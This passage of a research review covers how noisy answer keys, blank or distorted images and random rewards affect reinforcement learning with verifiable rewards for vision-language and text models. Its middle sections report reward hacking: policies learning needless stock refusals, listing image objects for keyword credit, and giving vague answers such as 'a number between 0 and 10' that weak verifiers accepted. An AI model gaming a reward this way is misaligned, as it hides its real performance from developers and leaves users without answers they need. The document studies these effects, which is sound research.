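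With no correct labels left, the pet classifier fell 4.5 points below its starting accuracy, while the screenshot models stayed at or above theirs. The answer format probably explains some of this difference. A policy that alternates between a few similar breeds will sometimes give the wrong breed that matches the corrupted label, but it is unlikely to click on an arbitrary patch of a screenshot. Each match is rewarded, which makes the right breed less likely. The screenshot runs also included a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the pet runs lacked.

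Object detection shows almost no loss at 50% noise. A rollout earned the reward only if its box overlapped the stored one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, so a box drawn around the real object could never match a key placed elsewhere. But the clean gain was only 6.44, so the 99% figure is again imprecise. The GSM8K result is stranger still, with a higher score when all the keys were wrong than when half were. This ordering may be chance, since the test also had 500 questions and the clean gain was 4.2 points.

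MMBench-GUI L2 was released after Qwen2.5-VL-3B's knowledge cut-off, so the model cannot have coped with the noise by recalling the right answers. Xu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the policies they had trained on ScreenSpot. The policy trained on clean labels scored 57.0 and the one trained with half its labels corrupted scored 53.8, keeping 73% of the clean run's gain, so the noise did not harm generalisation disproportionately.

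### Natural errors are less random

A randomly moved box is about the least harmful kind of wrong label. It bears no relation to the instruction, the policy seldom hits it, and 250 such boxes form no pattern that the policy could learn. Real annotation errors are different. In *UI-Ins*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 1,909 items from three widely used GUI collections and found flaws in 23.3% of them. Some instructions matched several elements on the screen, and others matched none.

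They also trained one model on the original data and another on a cleaned version, and the model trained on cleaned data did clearly better on several benchmarks. According to slides on the same work, Tongyi Lab's *UI-Ins* (2026), this was supervised fine-tuning on 340,000 original or 290,000 cleaned items, and cleaning brought the error rate below 8%. In the video experiments, supervised training was more sensitive to bad items than GRPO, so the comparison does not contradict the tolerance that Xu and colleagues found.

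Their clean condition probably contained errors too. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu et al., 2024) changed 144 of the 1,272 original ScreenSpot questions, or 11%, in its revised version of the benchmark. Some instructions named elements that were not in the screenshot, some had several valid answers, and some boxes were in the wrong place. If the 500 training items were typical, more than 50 of them needed revision, though some of the revisions only reworded instructions or replaced near-duplicates. The nominal 0% and 20% noise levels may have been closer to 10% and 30%. The test items came from the same source, so errors in them limit how high any score can be.

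Natural errors may therefore be either milder or worse than planted ones, and there is evidence for both. In Sun and colleagues' DeepVision experiment, items that Gemini had rejected made up 18% of the unverified set, and the policy trained on that set kept only 60% of the clean gain in mathematics. With a similar share of random errors, Xu and colleagues' models kept 80% to 97%. The tasks and the training differ too much for a strict comparison, but it is plausible that the natural errors did more harm, because DeepVision's pass-rate filter kept only keys that a model had matched, and hardly any of the moved boxes would have passed it.

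Yuan and colleagues studied a milder case, in which an instruction has more than one right answer. On a web page, the picture and the title of a product often link to the same place, but the answer key has a box around only one of them. A click on the other does what the instruction asks but earns no reward. To find such duplicates, they had a program click through the pages of a code-hosting site and record what each click did. Of 1,589 training items, 313 had at least one equivalent element outside the box.

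They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these items with GRPO, three times with the ordinary box reward and three times with a reward that also accepted the equivalent elements. On held-out page layouts, the average score rose from 78.4 to 85.2 with the box reward and to 85.0 with the corrected one. On three other test sets, the average scores under the two rewards were also within a quarter of a point of each other. So the defect, which affected a fifth of the items and which a correctness check might well have flagged as ambiguity, did not measurably lower scores.

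The theory predicts at most a delay here, since an incomplete answer key causes only false negatives. The trained models did not learn the annotators' arbitrary choices either. On 96 test items where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, they clicked the annotated copy less than 30% of the time but always reached the right outcome. However, the untrained model already reached the right outcome on 92% of these items, and Yuan and colleagues say this limits what the test could show.

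None of these tasks needs much reasoning. Choosing where to click or naming a breed takes a single step of recognition, which the models could often manage before training. In a geometry problem with several steps, a wrong answer key is more likely to match one of the policy's common mistakes. High tolerance for random label errors in screenshot tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy would tolerate the errors in a collection of mathematics problems.

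### Ambiguous items under an exploitable reward

Ambiguity did no damage in Yuan and colleagues' runs because no single habit earned the reward on all the ambiguous items. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that a single habit can earn on all such items. The models see an image with a question and must answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. An item is ambiguous if its risk is low or moderate, as might be true of a question about sharpening the knives in a photograph. The reference response to an ambiguous item answers the question and adds a short safety note.

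The main measure is the reward hacking rate, the share of the trained model's responses that a judge classifies as reward hacking. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response. Needless refusals, stock refusals, irrelevant or generic answers, and responses that merely look safe all count as reward hacking, whatever reward they earned. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate the rate among only those responses that earned more than the model's responses before reinforcement learning. This rate was higher in several settings, so the reward favoured the behaviour.

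The experiments compared three reward designs, each with and without ambiguous items. The table shows hacking rates, in per cent, for the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters.

| Reward design | What it scores | Clean items only | With ambiguous items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Whether the response refuses, given the risk label | 42.6 | 48.1 | 5.5 |
| Answer-aware | Also how many words it shares with the reference response | 25.5 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
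| Evidence-aware | Also whether it names things visible in the image | 27.7 | 36.7 | 9.0 |

Larger models hacked less, but ambiguous items also raised their hacking rates. With the answer-aware reward, the rate rose by 3.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Under the outcome-only design, the reward on an ambiguous item is 2.0 for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer, whatever the image shows. The program recognises refusals by phrases such as "I cannot", so a model can get the higher reward on every ambiguous item by repeating one memorised sentence. This is an exploitable error in the sense used earlier, and it can occur even when every reference response is correct. Solving each item again with a stronger model would not reveal it, because the fault is in the scoring rule. Changing the rule had a much larger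 effect than leaving out ambiguous items. With the same clean items, the answer-aware reward cut the hacking rate from 42.6% to 25.5%.

It is less certain that ambiguous training items made the policy worse, because Yao and colleagues added such items to the test set as well. The clean test has 320 items, and the ambiguous one has 512, of which 182 are ambiguous. If the 2-billion-parameter model still hacked 42.6% of the clear items after training on ambiguous ones, a hacking rate of 58% on the 182 ambiguous items would be enough to bring the total to 48.1%. The answer-aware results make it more plausible that the change in test items explains the increase. That design gives a slightly higher reward for answering an ambiguous item than for refusing it, yet the hacking rate rose by almost as much. Testing both policies on the same questions would show whether training on ambiguous items made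 the policy worse.

A policy can earn credit from the evidence-aware reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question. Before training, a model listed about 19 visible objects, attributes or actions for each image. The reward gives credit for mentioning them and deducts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response. Adding this reward to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate on clean items by 2.2 to 3.4 points at all four model sizes.

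Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the crude keyword check. They base this on a separate experiment on chart questions, in which a large model judged whether the response was grounded in the image and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Their explanation is reasonable, but the task changed along with the check. All the hacking rates also depend on one judge from the same model family as the policies, and no human labels confirm its decisions.

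### A faulty reward in one domain

Xu and colleagues' models still learned from the correctly labeled screenshots when others had wrong boxes. An exploitable reward may do wider damage when a policy trains on many kinds of task at once. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two multimodal models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a training run in which the verifier for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the verifiers for two groups of general image questions were not.

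On general questions about single images, the policy changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On questions about several images, it learned shortcuts that the verifier repeatedly accepted. After about step 150, the reward in science and mathematics stopped rising, although the verifier for those subjects was sound. Scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, which test those subjects, dropped sharply. The developers attribute a collapse across all domains to the multi-image reward, and contrast this with findings that random rewards can sometimes help.

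They also report that the policy learned to exploit the verifier in pilot runs of more than 500 steps. It answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativistic speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light", and some of the model judges accepted such answers. Checking the training items for correctness would not have prevented this, since the judges could accept these answers even when the key was right.

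The account supports the claim that one bad reward can spoil a whole run, but it does not show how bad the reward has to be, because the developers report no error rates for the weak verifiers and no matching run with repaired ones. The two weak verifiers were also used together, so it is hard to confirm that the multi-image one caused the collapse.

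## Experiments that remove, replace or distort the image

When an image is missing or belongs to another question, the policy can still earn the reward by using the text or guessing. Several groups have tested what a policy learns under these conditions by blanking, removing or distorting the images while keeping the answer keys unchanged.

### Training without the picture

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 Geometry3K items for 100 steps of GRPO. Their four conditions differed only in what came with each question: the real image, a caption written by the same model without access to the question, nothing, or a uniform gray canvas. They ran each condition with three seeds and rewarded only correct answers. They tested every policy on 601 other questions, with and without the real images. The untrained model got 17.5% right with images and 6.8% without. The table shows the gains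 over those scores, in percentage points.

| Supplied with each training question | Gain, tested with real images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

Ye and colleagues use "blind gain" to mean an improvement from training without visual information. The blind gain was larger still for the 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained once per condition. Training with real images raised its number of correct answers from 141 to 290. Training with gray canvases raised it to 257, which is 78% of the gain from real images (95% interval, 64% to 92%).

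The last column of the table shows that no policy gained more than 5 points when tested without images. The policies had therefore not simply learned to guess answers from the wording, and those trained without images were still using them at test time. Training presumably improved some skill other than reading images. On the geometry item from the first section, for instance, a policy could learn from text alone how to turn a ratio into two angles, and then read the figure with whatever skill it already had.

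Better formatting can't fully explain the gain from training without the real images. A policy that learns to state its answer clearly will score higher on any test, so Ye and colleagues looked at the 497 questions on which the untrained model had already given an answer that the program could extract. On those questions, training on gray canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training on real images.

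*SeePhys Pro* (2026), an earlier study of physics questions, also found blind gains and traced them to the text. The gains shrank as the experimenters deleted more of the training questions' wording, and deleting all of it brought them close to zero on two physics benchmarks. This fits how GRPO works, since it can learn from a question with a blank image if some rollouts reach the answer key from the text and others don't. With gray canvases, the untrained 3B model answered 9% of the Geometry3K test questions correctly. If the training questions were similar, up to 38% of groups of five rollouts would have contained both right and wrong answers.

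### Policies that score as well without the picture

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on ViRL39K, a public collection of image questions, and removed or blanked the images only at test time. The accuracy of the policy trained with GRPO hardly fell. For a policy trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removing the images raised accuracy on MathVista by 3.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that such policies have become "blind reasoners" that rely on linguistic shortcuts.

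That is hard to reconcile with the results on Geometry3K, where the policies trained on real images fell from about 41% correct to about 10% when the test images were missing. The training data explains part of the difference, because many ViRL39K questions can evidently be answered without their images. On a sample of that dataset, Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, kept 73% of its accuracy on free-form questions when it received no image. They also trained and tested a 3B policy on ViRL39K with gray canvases instead of the images, and it gained 14.9 points, compared with 20.4 for one that had real images throughout.

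It is still puzzling that a policy did better on MathVista without images than with them. Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on a mixture that was two-thirds ViRL39K, and it scored 69.6% on MathVista with images and 36.7% without. Their run lasted only 30 steps and included a KL penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues made three passes through the data without one, so longer training without a KL penalty may weaken the dependence on images. Someone should replicate the MathVista result before anyone draws general conclusions about RLVR.

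Gao and colleagues' remedy adds three terms to the training objective. The first favours responses whose probabilities change when a mask hides parts of the picture, and the second favours responses whose probabilities stay the same when the picture has a little noise. The third penalises uncertainty, because a policy could otherwise keep its probabilities the same by spreading them evenly over all possible words. These terms raised the 7B model's average from 62.0 to 65.2 on mathematical benchmarks and from 70.4 to 76.4 on medical ones. Higher scores alone don't show that the policy uses the picture more, because policies trained on gray canvases also score higher.

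### What benchmark scores conceal

To find out which visual skills had improved, Ye and colleagues built tests from pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair have the same question but different answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice and scores zero. One test marks the point in a plot that the model has to read. Another only names the point in the question, so the model has to find it first.

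Training on Geometry3K improved the 3B policies' scores on reading a marked value by 14.3 points with real images and 13.8 points with gray canvases. Their scores on finding a named point barely changed from the initial 45.5%. They rose 1.8 points with real images, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero, and fell 2.8 points with gray canvases. The 7B model improved at finding points by 3.5 points with real images, while its 1.2-point gain with gray canvases could be chance.

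Longer training made the split worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model in two runs of 400 steps each, with real images throughout. The table shows the results of both runs as percentages.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Finding a named point, run 1 | Finding a named point, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
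| 300 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

By the end, both policies were more than 4 points worse than the untrained model at finding a named point, yet more than 26 points better on the benchmark. A developer who watched only the benchmark would have seen a large gain, with some decline after step 200. It is uncertain why point-finding got worse. Unlike the 100-step runs, these runs also used unfiltered data, added a format reward and updated the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into numerical input for the language model, and any of these differences could have contributed.

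Each of the three policies trained on gray canvases failed on between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. On the individual pictures that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 39 cases out of 40. The most common wrong answer was 1 where the right answer was −1. Policies trained on real images often made the same mistakes, so the training pictures can't have caused them. This is a problem for anyone concerned about wrong answer keys, because leaving out a minus sign when typing a key produces the same wrong answer that these policies tend to give.

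Because models also improve when trained on blank images, the harm from missing pictures is hard to detect. If a fifth of the pictures in a collection like Geometry3K were blank, and the gains from blank and real items combined in proportion to their share of the data, the 3B model would lose about 2.3 points of its 23.8-point gain and the 7B model about 1.1 of its 24.8. Nobody has tested whether the gains combine this way. The standard error of a single score on 601 questions is about 2 points, so a developer could easily miss the loss or attribute it to chance, even if the policy had learned less about reading diagrams.

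### Scenes that need the picture

Ye and colleagues then made training items that a policy cannot solve from the text alone. One scene is a plot with eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The policy has to compare the heights of the points, find that K8 is the lowest, and read its x-coordinate, which is −1.

A second version of the picture moves K8 to (6, −1) and changes nothing else. K8 is still the lowest point and the question has the same wording, but the answer is now 6, so a policy that always answers −1 will get only one of the two pictures right. In easier versions of the question, used only for testing, the text names K8, or names it and adds an arrow. Ye and colleagues use the name "discovery" for the hardest version, where the policy has to work out which point the question means.

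The training set had 2,880 prompts, generated from scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half were discovery questions and half asked only for the label of the point. Before training, the 7B model answered each prompt 16 times without the image, and only 133 of the 46,080 responses were correct. With the image, 92.9% of the prompts produced both right and wrong responses and had a higher success rate than without it. Guessing can't earn reward on such prompts, but they aren't too hard for the model to learn from.

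With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on new scenes with 20 points, more than any in training, rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on the same prompts with gray canvases left accuracy at 38.5% after 30 steps, slightly below where it began. Ye and colleagues stopped the gray-canvas runs there, so that result should be compared with the 74.0%. They repeated the comparison with four seeds, and the gap between real images and gray canvases was between 33.5 and 38.0 percentage points each time. The skill also carried over to the separate test of finding a named point, where 100 steps with real images raised the score from 76.8% to 94.8%.

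The model learned so little from gray canvases here because almost none of its answers were correct. When given a gray canvas, the untrained 7B model answered 0 to every discovery question, and 0 was never correct. At the first step, only 2% to 5% of discovery groups with gray canvases contained both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 58% to 67% with real images. The policy still earned the half of the reward that depended on formatting, and its formatting became perfect.

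The effect of training on an item with a blank image depends on whether the policy can reach the answer key from the text alone. If it can, training strengthens whatever non-visual method reaches the key. Otherwise the item has almost no effect, like an item with a wrong key that the policy never matches.

The vision encoder was frozen in these runs, so the language model received the same visual input from the plots before and after training and had learned to make better use of it. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* for models trained to act in four simulated environments. Reinforcement learning improved the models' answers to visual questions about their surroundings and increased the attention they paid to the image, but simple classifiers could extract only about as much information from the vision encoder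 as before. Forcing an untrained model to attend more to the image recovered part of the improvement. These results count against any general claim that RLVR makes models blind. Whether it does seems to depend on what the training items require.

### Questions that the text already answers

An item can be sound and still not require its picture. *Truth in the Few* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MM-Eureka's training data. The picture shows a paper sector that folds into a cone, and the question asks for the cone's height. But the text also states that the sector has an arc length of 6π and an angle of 120°, which is enough to find the height without the picture. An arc of 120° is a third of a circle, so the full circle's circumference would be 18π and the sector's radius is 9. The arc becomes the rim of the cone, so the base has a radius of 3. The height is therefore √(81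 − 9), or about 8.5.

A correctness check would rightly pass this item. The item can teach a policy geometry, but it provides no incentive to learn to read a diagram.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of such items directly by adding a caption to each prompt in the coordinate scenes while keeping the real pictures. Every picture and answer key was correct. The untrained model could answer 58% of the discovery questions on 8-point scenes from the caption alone. By step 30, the policies trained with captions earned the correctness reward on 97% to 99% of rollouts, about as often as the policies trained without them. When tested with only the picture, though, they had gained 12.0 points on discovery, against 32.3 for the policies trained without captions. A developer could not have detected this difference from the reward curve.

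To find items like the cone, Li and colleagues have the untrained model answer each question several times with the picture and several times without. They subtract the two success rates:

$$D = \text{pass rate with the image} - \text{pass rate without it}$$

They keep an item only if its $D$ exceeds the average by at least half a standard deviation. Another filter removes items on which the model's attention concentrates on irrelevant words or punctuation, and a last step swaps the easiest remaining items for harder ones. These steps reduced MM-Eureka's 54,931 items to 5,159. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.0 on six benchmarks after training on the reduced set, compared with 54.3 after training on the full set and 50.6 before training.

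The full procedure changes several things at once, but Li and colleagues also tested the text comparison alone. With training held at 40 steps, it raised scores by 1.1 to 2.0 points on four benchmarks. This gain may not come entirely from removing questions that can be answered from the text. $D$ is zero for any item whose answer key the model never matches, so the filter also removes very hard items and many items with wrong keys.

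A collection can also include text-answerable items and still be useful. Ye and colleagues mixed their coordinate scenes with ordinary ViRL39K questions, keeping the total number of prompts fixed. Training on ordinary questions alone left discovery on 20-point development scenes almost unchanged, at 46.0% compared with 47.0% before training. A mixture with one third coordinate scenes added 27.5 points, and coordinate scenes alone added 33.0. The ordinary questions therefore replaced some coordinate scenes without preventing the policy from learning from the rest. They also helped maintain performance on held-out ViRL39K questions, where the policy trained only on coordinate scenes dropped from 50.9% to 41.9%, while the one-third mixture scored 51.9%. Each mixture had only one run, but the differences are large.

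### Distorted pictures with correct keys

Distorting the image can sometimes help training. *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) samples 12 rollouts for each item, six from the original image and six from a copy with Gaussian noise, which looks like heavy grain. GRPO compares all 12 as one group, and the update treats every response as if the policy had written it in answer to the clean image. If the noise makes the policy misread an angle and get the wrong answer, the update makes that misreading less likely when the image is clean. If the policy reaches the right answer despite the noise, that reasoning becomes more likely. The noise fades out during training.

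The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 12 rollouts per item for both. One pair of runs used 2,100 items from Geometry3K, and the other used 6,400 from MMK12. HallusionBench tests visual perception.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, Geometry3K | NoisyRollout, Geometry3K | GRPO, MMK12 | NoisyRollout, MMK12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
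| MathVision | 25.0 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| MathVista | 67.5 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 74.5 |
| WeMath | 63.1 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| HallusionBench | 64.6 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Average | 53.3 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The method's average advantage over GRPO ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 points across four random orderings of the Geometry3K data. With a 32B model, its advantage was just under one point on either dataset. When Gao and colleagues retrained the method on ViRL39K, it beat GRPO by 3.0 points on mathematics with a 3B model but equalled it with a 7B model. The benefit is probably real, though it seems to vary with the model and the data.

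Noise helps only up to a sharp limit. Accuracy on the Geometry3K test set rose from 51.4% without noise to 54.9% at a strength of 500 on Liu and colleagues' scale. At 550 it dropped to 39.6%, about the same as the untrained model, and at 600 training broke down completely. Liu and colleagues also tried cropping and rotating the images. These changes often destroyed information the policy needed, so the rollouts from altered images kept failing and training again became unstable.

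The effect of distorting an image depends on whether the evidence needed for the answer survives. Gao and colleagues found that noise changed the untrained 7B model's average score on mathematical benchmarks by only 0.2 points, whereas masking parts of the image lowered it by 15.4. The safe amount of noise also depends on the subject. In their method, the strongest noise worked best for mathematics and the weakest for medical images, where the answer may lie in a small lesion.

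NoisyRollout's benefit came from updating the policy on the clean image, even for responses generated from a noisy one. When Liu and colleagues instead updated the policy on whichever image had produced each response, they found no meaningful improvement over GRPO. The method therefore isn't evidence that developers can leave poor scans in their data, because a developer with only a poor scan has no clean image to use. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) also depends on having a clean image. It removes the relevant evidence from an image, collects the wrong responses that result, and penalises them under the intact image.

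### From a blank picture to a wrong one

An obvious way to test the effect of mismatched images would be to swap images among some training items, leave the answer keys unchanged, and run GRPO. No published study appears to have done this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) includes wrong images in its training groups, some from the same subject area and some from others, but it uses them to teach models to decline rather than to reward the answer to the original image.

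The gray-canvas results are the nearest substitute, but they need careful interpretation because a gray canvas withholds evidence, while a mismatched picture supplies evidence that contradicts the text. In the earlier example, the text asks for the area of a square with side 6, the picture shows a 6 by 4 rectangle, and the key is 36. With a gray canvas, all eight rollouts would probably answer 36, and the group would produce no update. With the rectangle, perhaps three of the eight would use the picture and answer 24. The five that ignored it would then get an advantage of about +0.77, and the other three would get −1.29. In this case the wrong picture does more harm than no picture, because training penalizes the rollouts that used the picture.

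In other cases a wrong picture should be nearly harmless. If someone mixed up the two K8 plots, the key would be −1 but the picture would show K8 at 6. A policy that read the plot correctly would always answer 6 and never earn the correctness reward, so the item would be wasted. Collections differ in how often the text alone leads to the key, as it does for the square.

If mismatches do teach a policy to rely less on images, ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to measure the harm. Training without images still produced more than half the usual benchmark gain, and benchmark scores stayed high while the ability to find a named point declined. The benchmark gap in Sun and colleagues' DeepVision experiment may therefore understate how much the rejected items harmed visual skill. Paired images like the two K8 plots would be a better test, since a policy that ignores them scores zero.

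Li and colleagues' comparison of pass rates might also catch many mismatches before training, without a stronger model. On the square item, the policy succeeds in five of eight attempts with the picture and in all eight without it, so $D$ is −0.375 and the filter drops the item. If the key depends on a picture that is no longer in the item, the policy fails either way, $D$ is about zero, and the filter drops that item too. But the filter would keep a wrong key that the policy reaches by misreading the right picture, such as the 54 in the geometry item, and it would drop sound questions like the cone.

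## Text-only experiments with random rewards and wrong answer keys

Doubts about strict correctness filtering began with experiments on text-only language models. If a model improves when its rewards are random, it is reasonable to ask whether every answer key has to be right. Other text-only experiments have since found that wrong answer keys clearly reduce performance.

### Improvement from random rewards

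Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on the DeepScaleR set of mathematics problems. They varied only the rule that decides which responses earn a reward of 1. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of MATH-500 correctly. The table shows how many points it gained under each rule.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
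| True keys | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it gives the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong keys | it gives that most common answer, on problems where the answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong keys are model-aligned in the sense used earlier, since they are the model's own most common wrong answers. On AIME 2024, wrong keys and random rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true keys. The advantage of true keys was much clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. There, the flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

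The effect also depended on the model. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models improved little under the flawed rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something that only the Qwen model did. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, it wrote a Python program and then invented its output, because it could not run code. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

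Prompting alone, without any training, produces some of the gain. When Shao and colleagues made the model open every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the gains reported in several papers with other baseline scores, argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform better prompting. Random rewards outperform the Python prompt here, but by only 6.4 points.

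### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping keeps the effects of random rewards from fully cancelling out over many updates, even though such rewards favour no particular response. Clipping is the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a word. Once the probability has changed by more than about 20%, the algorithm ignores any reward that would move it further but still counts those that would move it back.

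This rule treats likely and unlikely words differently. A word with a probability of 0.10 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, where the remaining updates tend to push it down. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only hit the lower limit, at 0.68, where the remaining updates push it up. Over hundreds of steps, clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, including code. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady rise in code and accuracy disappeared. But runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance.

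Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward training several times and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The repeated runs are stronger evidence than this ratio, because the unclipped part points in a random direction each time and largely cancels out. A much smaller correction could still matter more if it always points in the same direction.

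Chen and colleagues explain the gains by the strength of the model instead. If most rollouts in a group are right, a coin toss has few wrong ones to reward by mistake. For a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ right answers, they measure the expected damage as

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 if only two are right. In every case, this damage equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given to the right answers. The formula can help explain why scores fluctuate less for strong models, but not where an improvement comes from.

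Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their formula that a model's strength matters. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping, whereas the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for both the Llama model's base and its teacher included MATH-500 material, so memorization is a possible explanation.

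Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) favour memorization as the explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and gave the right answer to 2%.

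Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 operations each. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed small, unstable gains at best with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded instead of right ones. They also found that the official chat template lowers the untrained model's MATH-500 score, so part of the apparent gain from training only makes up for the unfamiliar prompt.

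The arithmetic test isolates the effect of memory less well than Wu and colleagues suggest. Its problems were new, but they also differed in kind from those in MATH-500, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. The model was also less certain of its words in long calculations, often giving them probabilities near 0.5, where clipping has little effect in either direction. Random rewards could therefore fail on the arithmetic problems even if memory played no part in their success on MATH-500.

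In the DeepVision paper, Sun and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' work as evidence that flawed rewards can produce gains. Wu and colleagues do reproduce such gains on MATH-500, but they argue that the gains come from recalling leaked problems and should not count as learning. Their work is a better reason to test on new problems than to tolerate bad answer keys.

### The same rewards on different checkpoints

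Leaked test questions cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards sometimes help on newly created problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random and correct rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. They trained each version for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic word problems.

An early version of the model barely improved with either correct or random rewards. In the version from the end of general pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. In a version from early in the next stage, which used more selected and task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. The eight runs varied widely, and the four that ended between 59.0% and 77.5% accounted for most of the gain. Across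 twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether rollout quality could explain the difference, as the argument from model strength implies. They trained the version from the end of pre-training and the slightly later version on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On the earlier version's rollouts, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. On the later version's rollouts, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. The gain therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the rollouts.

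In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings of text. With the instruction to solve a mathematics problem still in place, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from nonsense questions and random rewards, so training must have improved its use of abilities it already had. They acknowledge that this improvement could be as superficial as a more reliable way of writing out answers.

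Habits and memory could both play a role in these results, and Gupta and Joshi treat the mechanism as an open question. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not mean the models have become more capable. The random-reward result is therefore weak evidence about filtering, since it mostly measures how much of a benchmark gain is possible without information about right answers. The run with wrong answer keys is more relevant to defective datasets.

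### Wrong keys that turned out to be right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key gave only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

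Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem and its original key and listed every correct answer.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong key with that list.
3. If the program found no match, GPT-5 judged whether the key was nevertheless equivalent to one of the answers.
4. People inspected 100 of these judgments, added any mistakes they found to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

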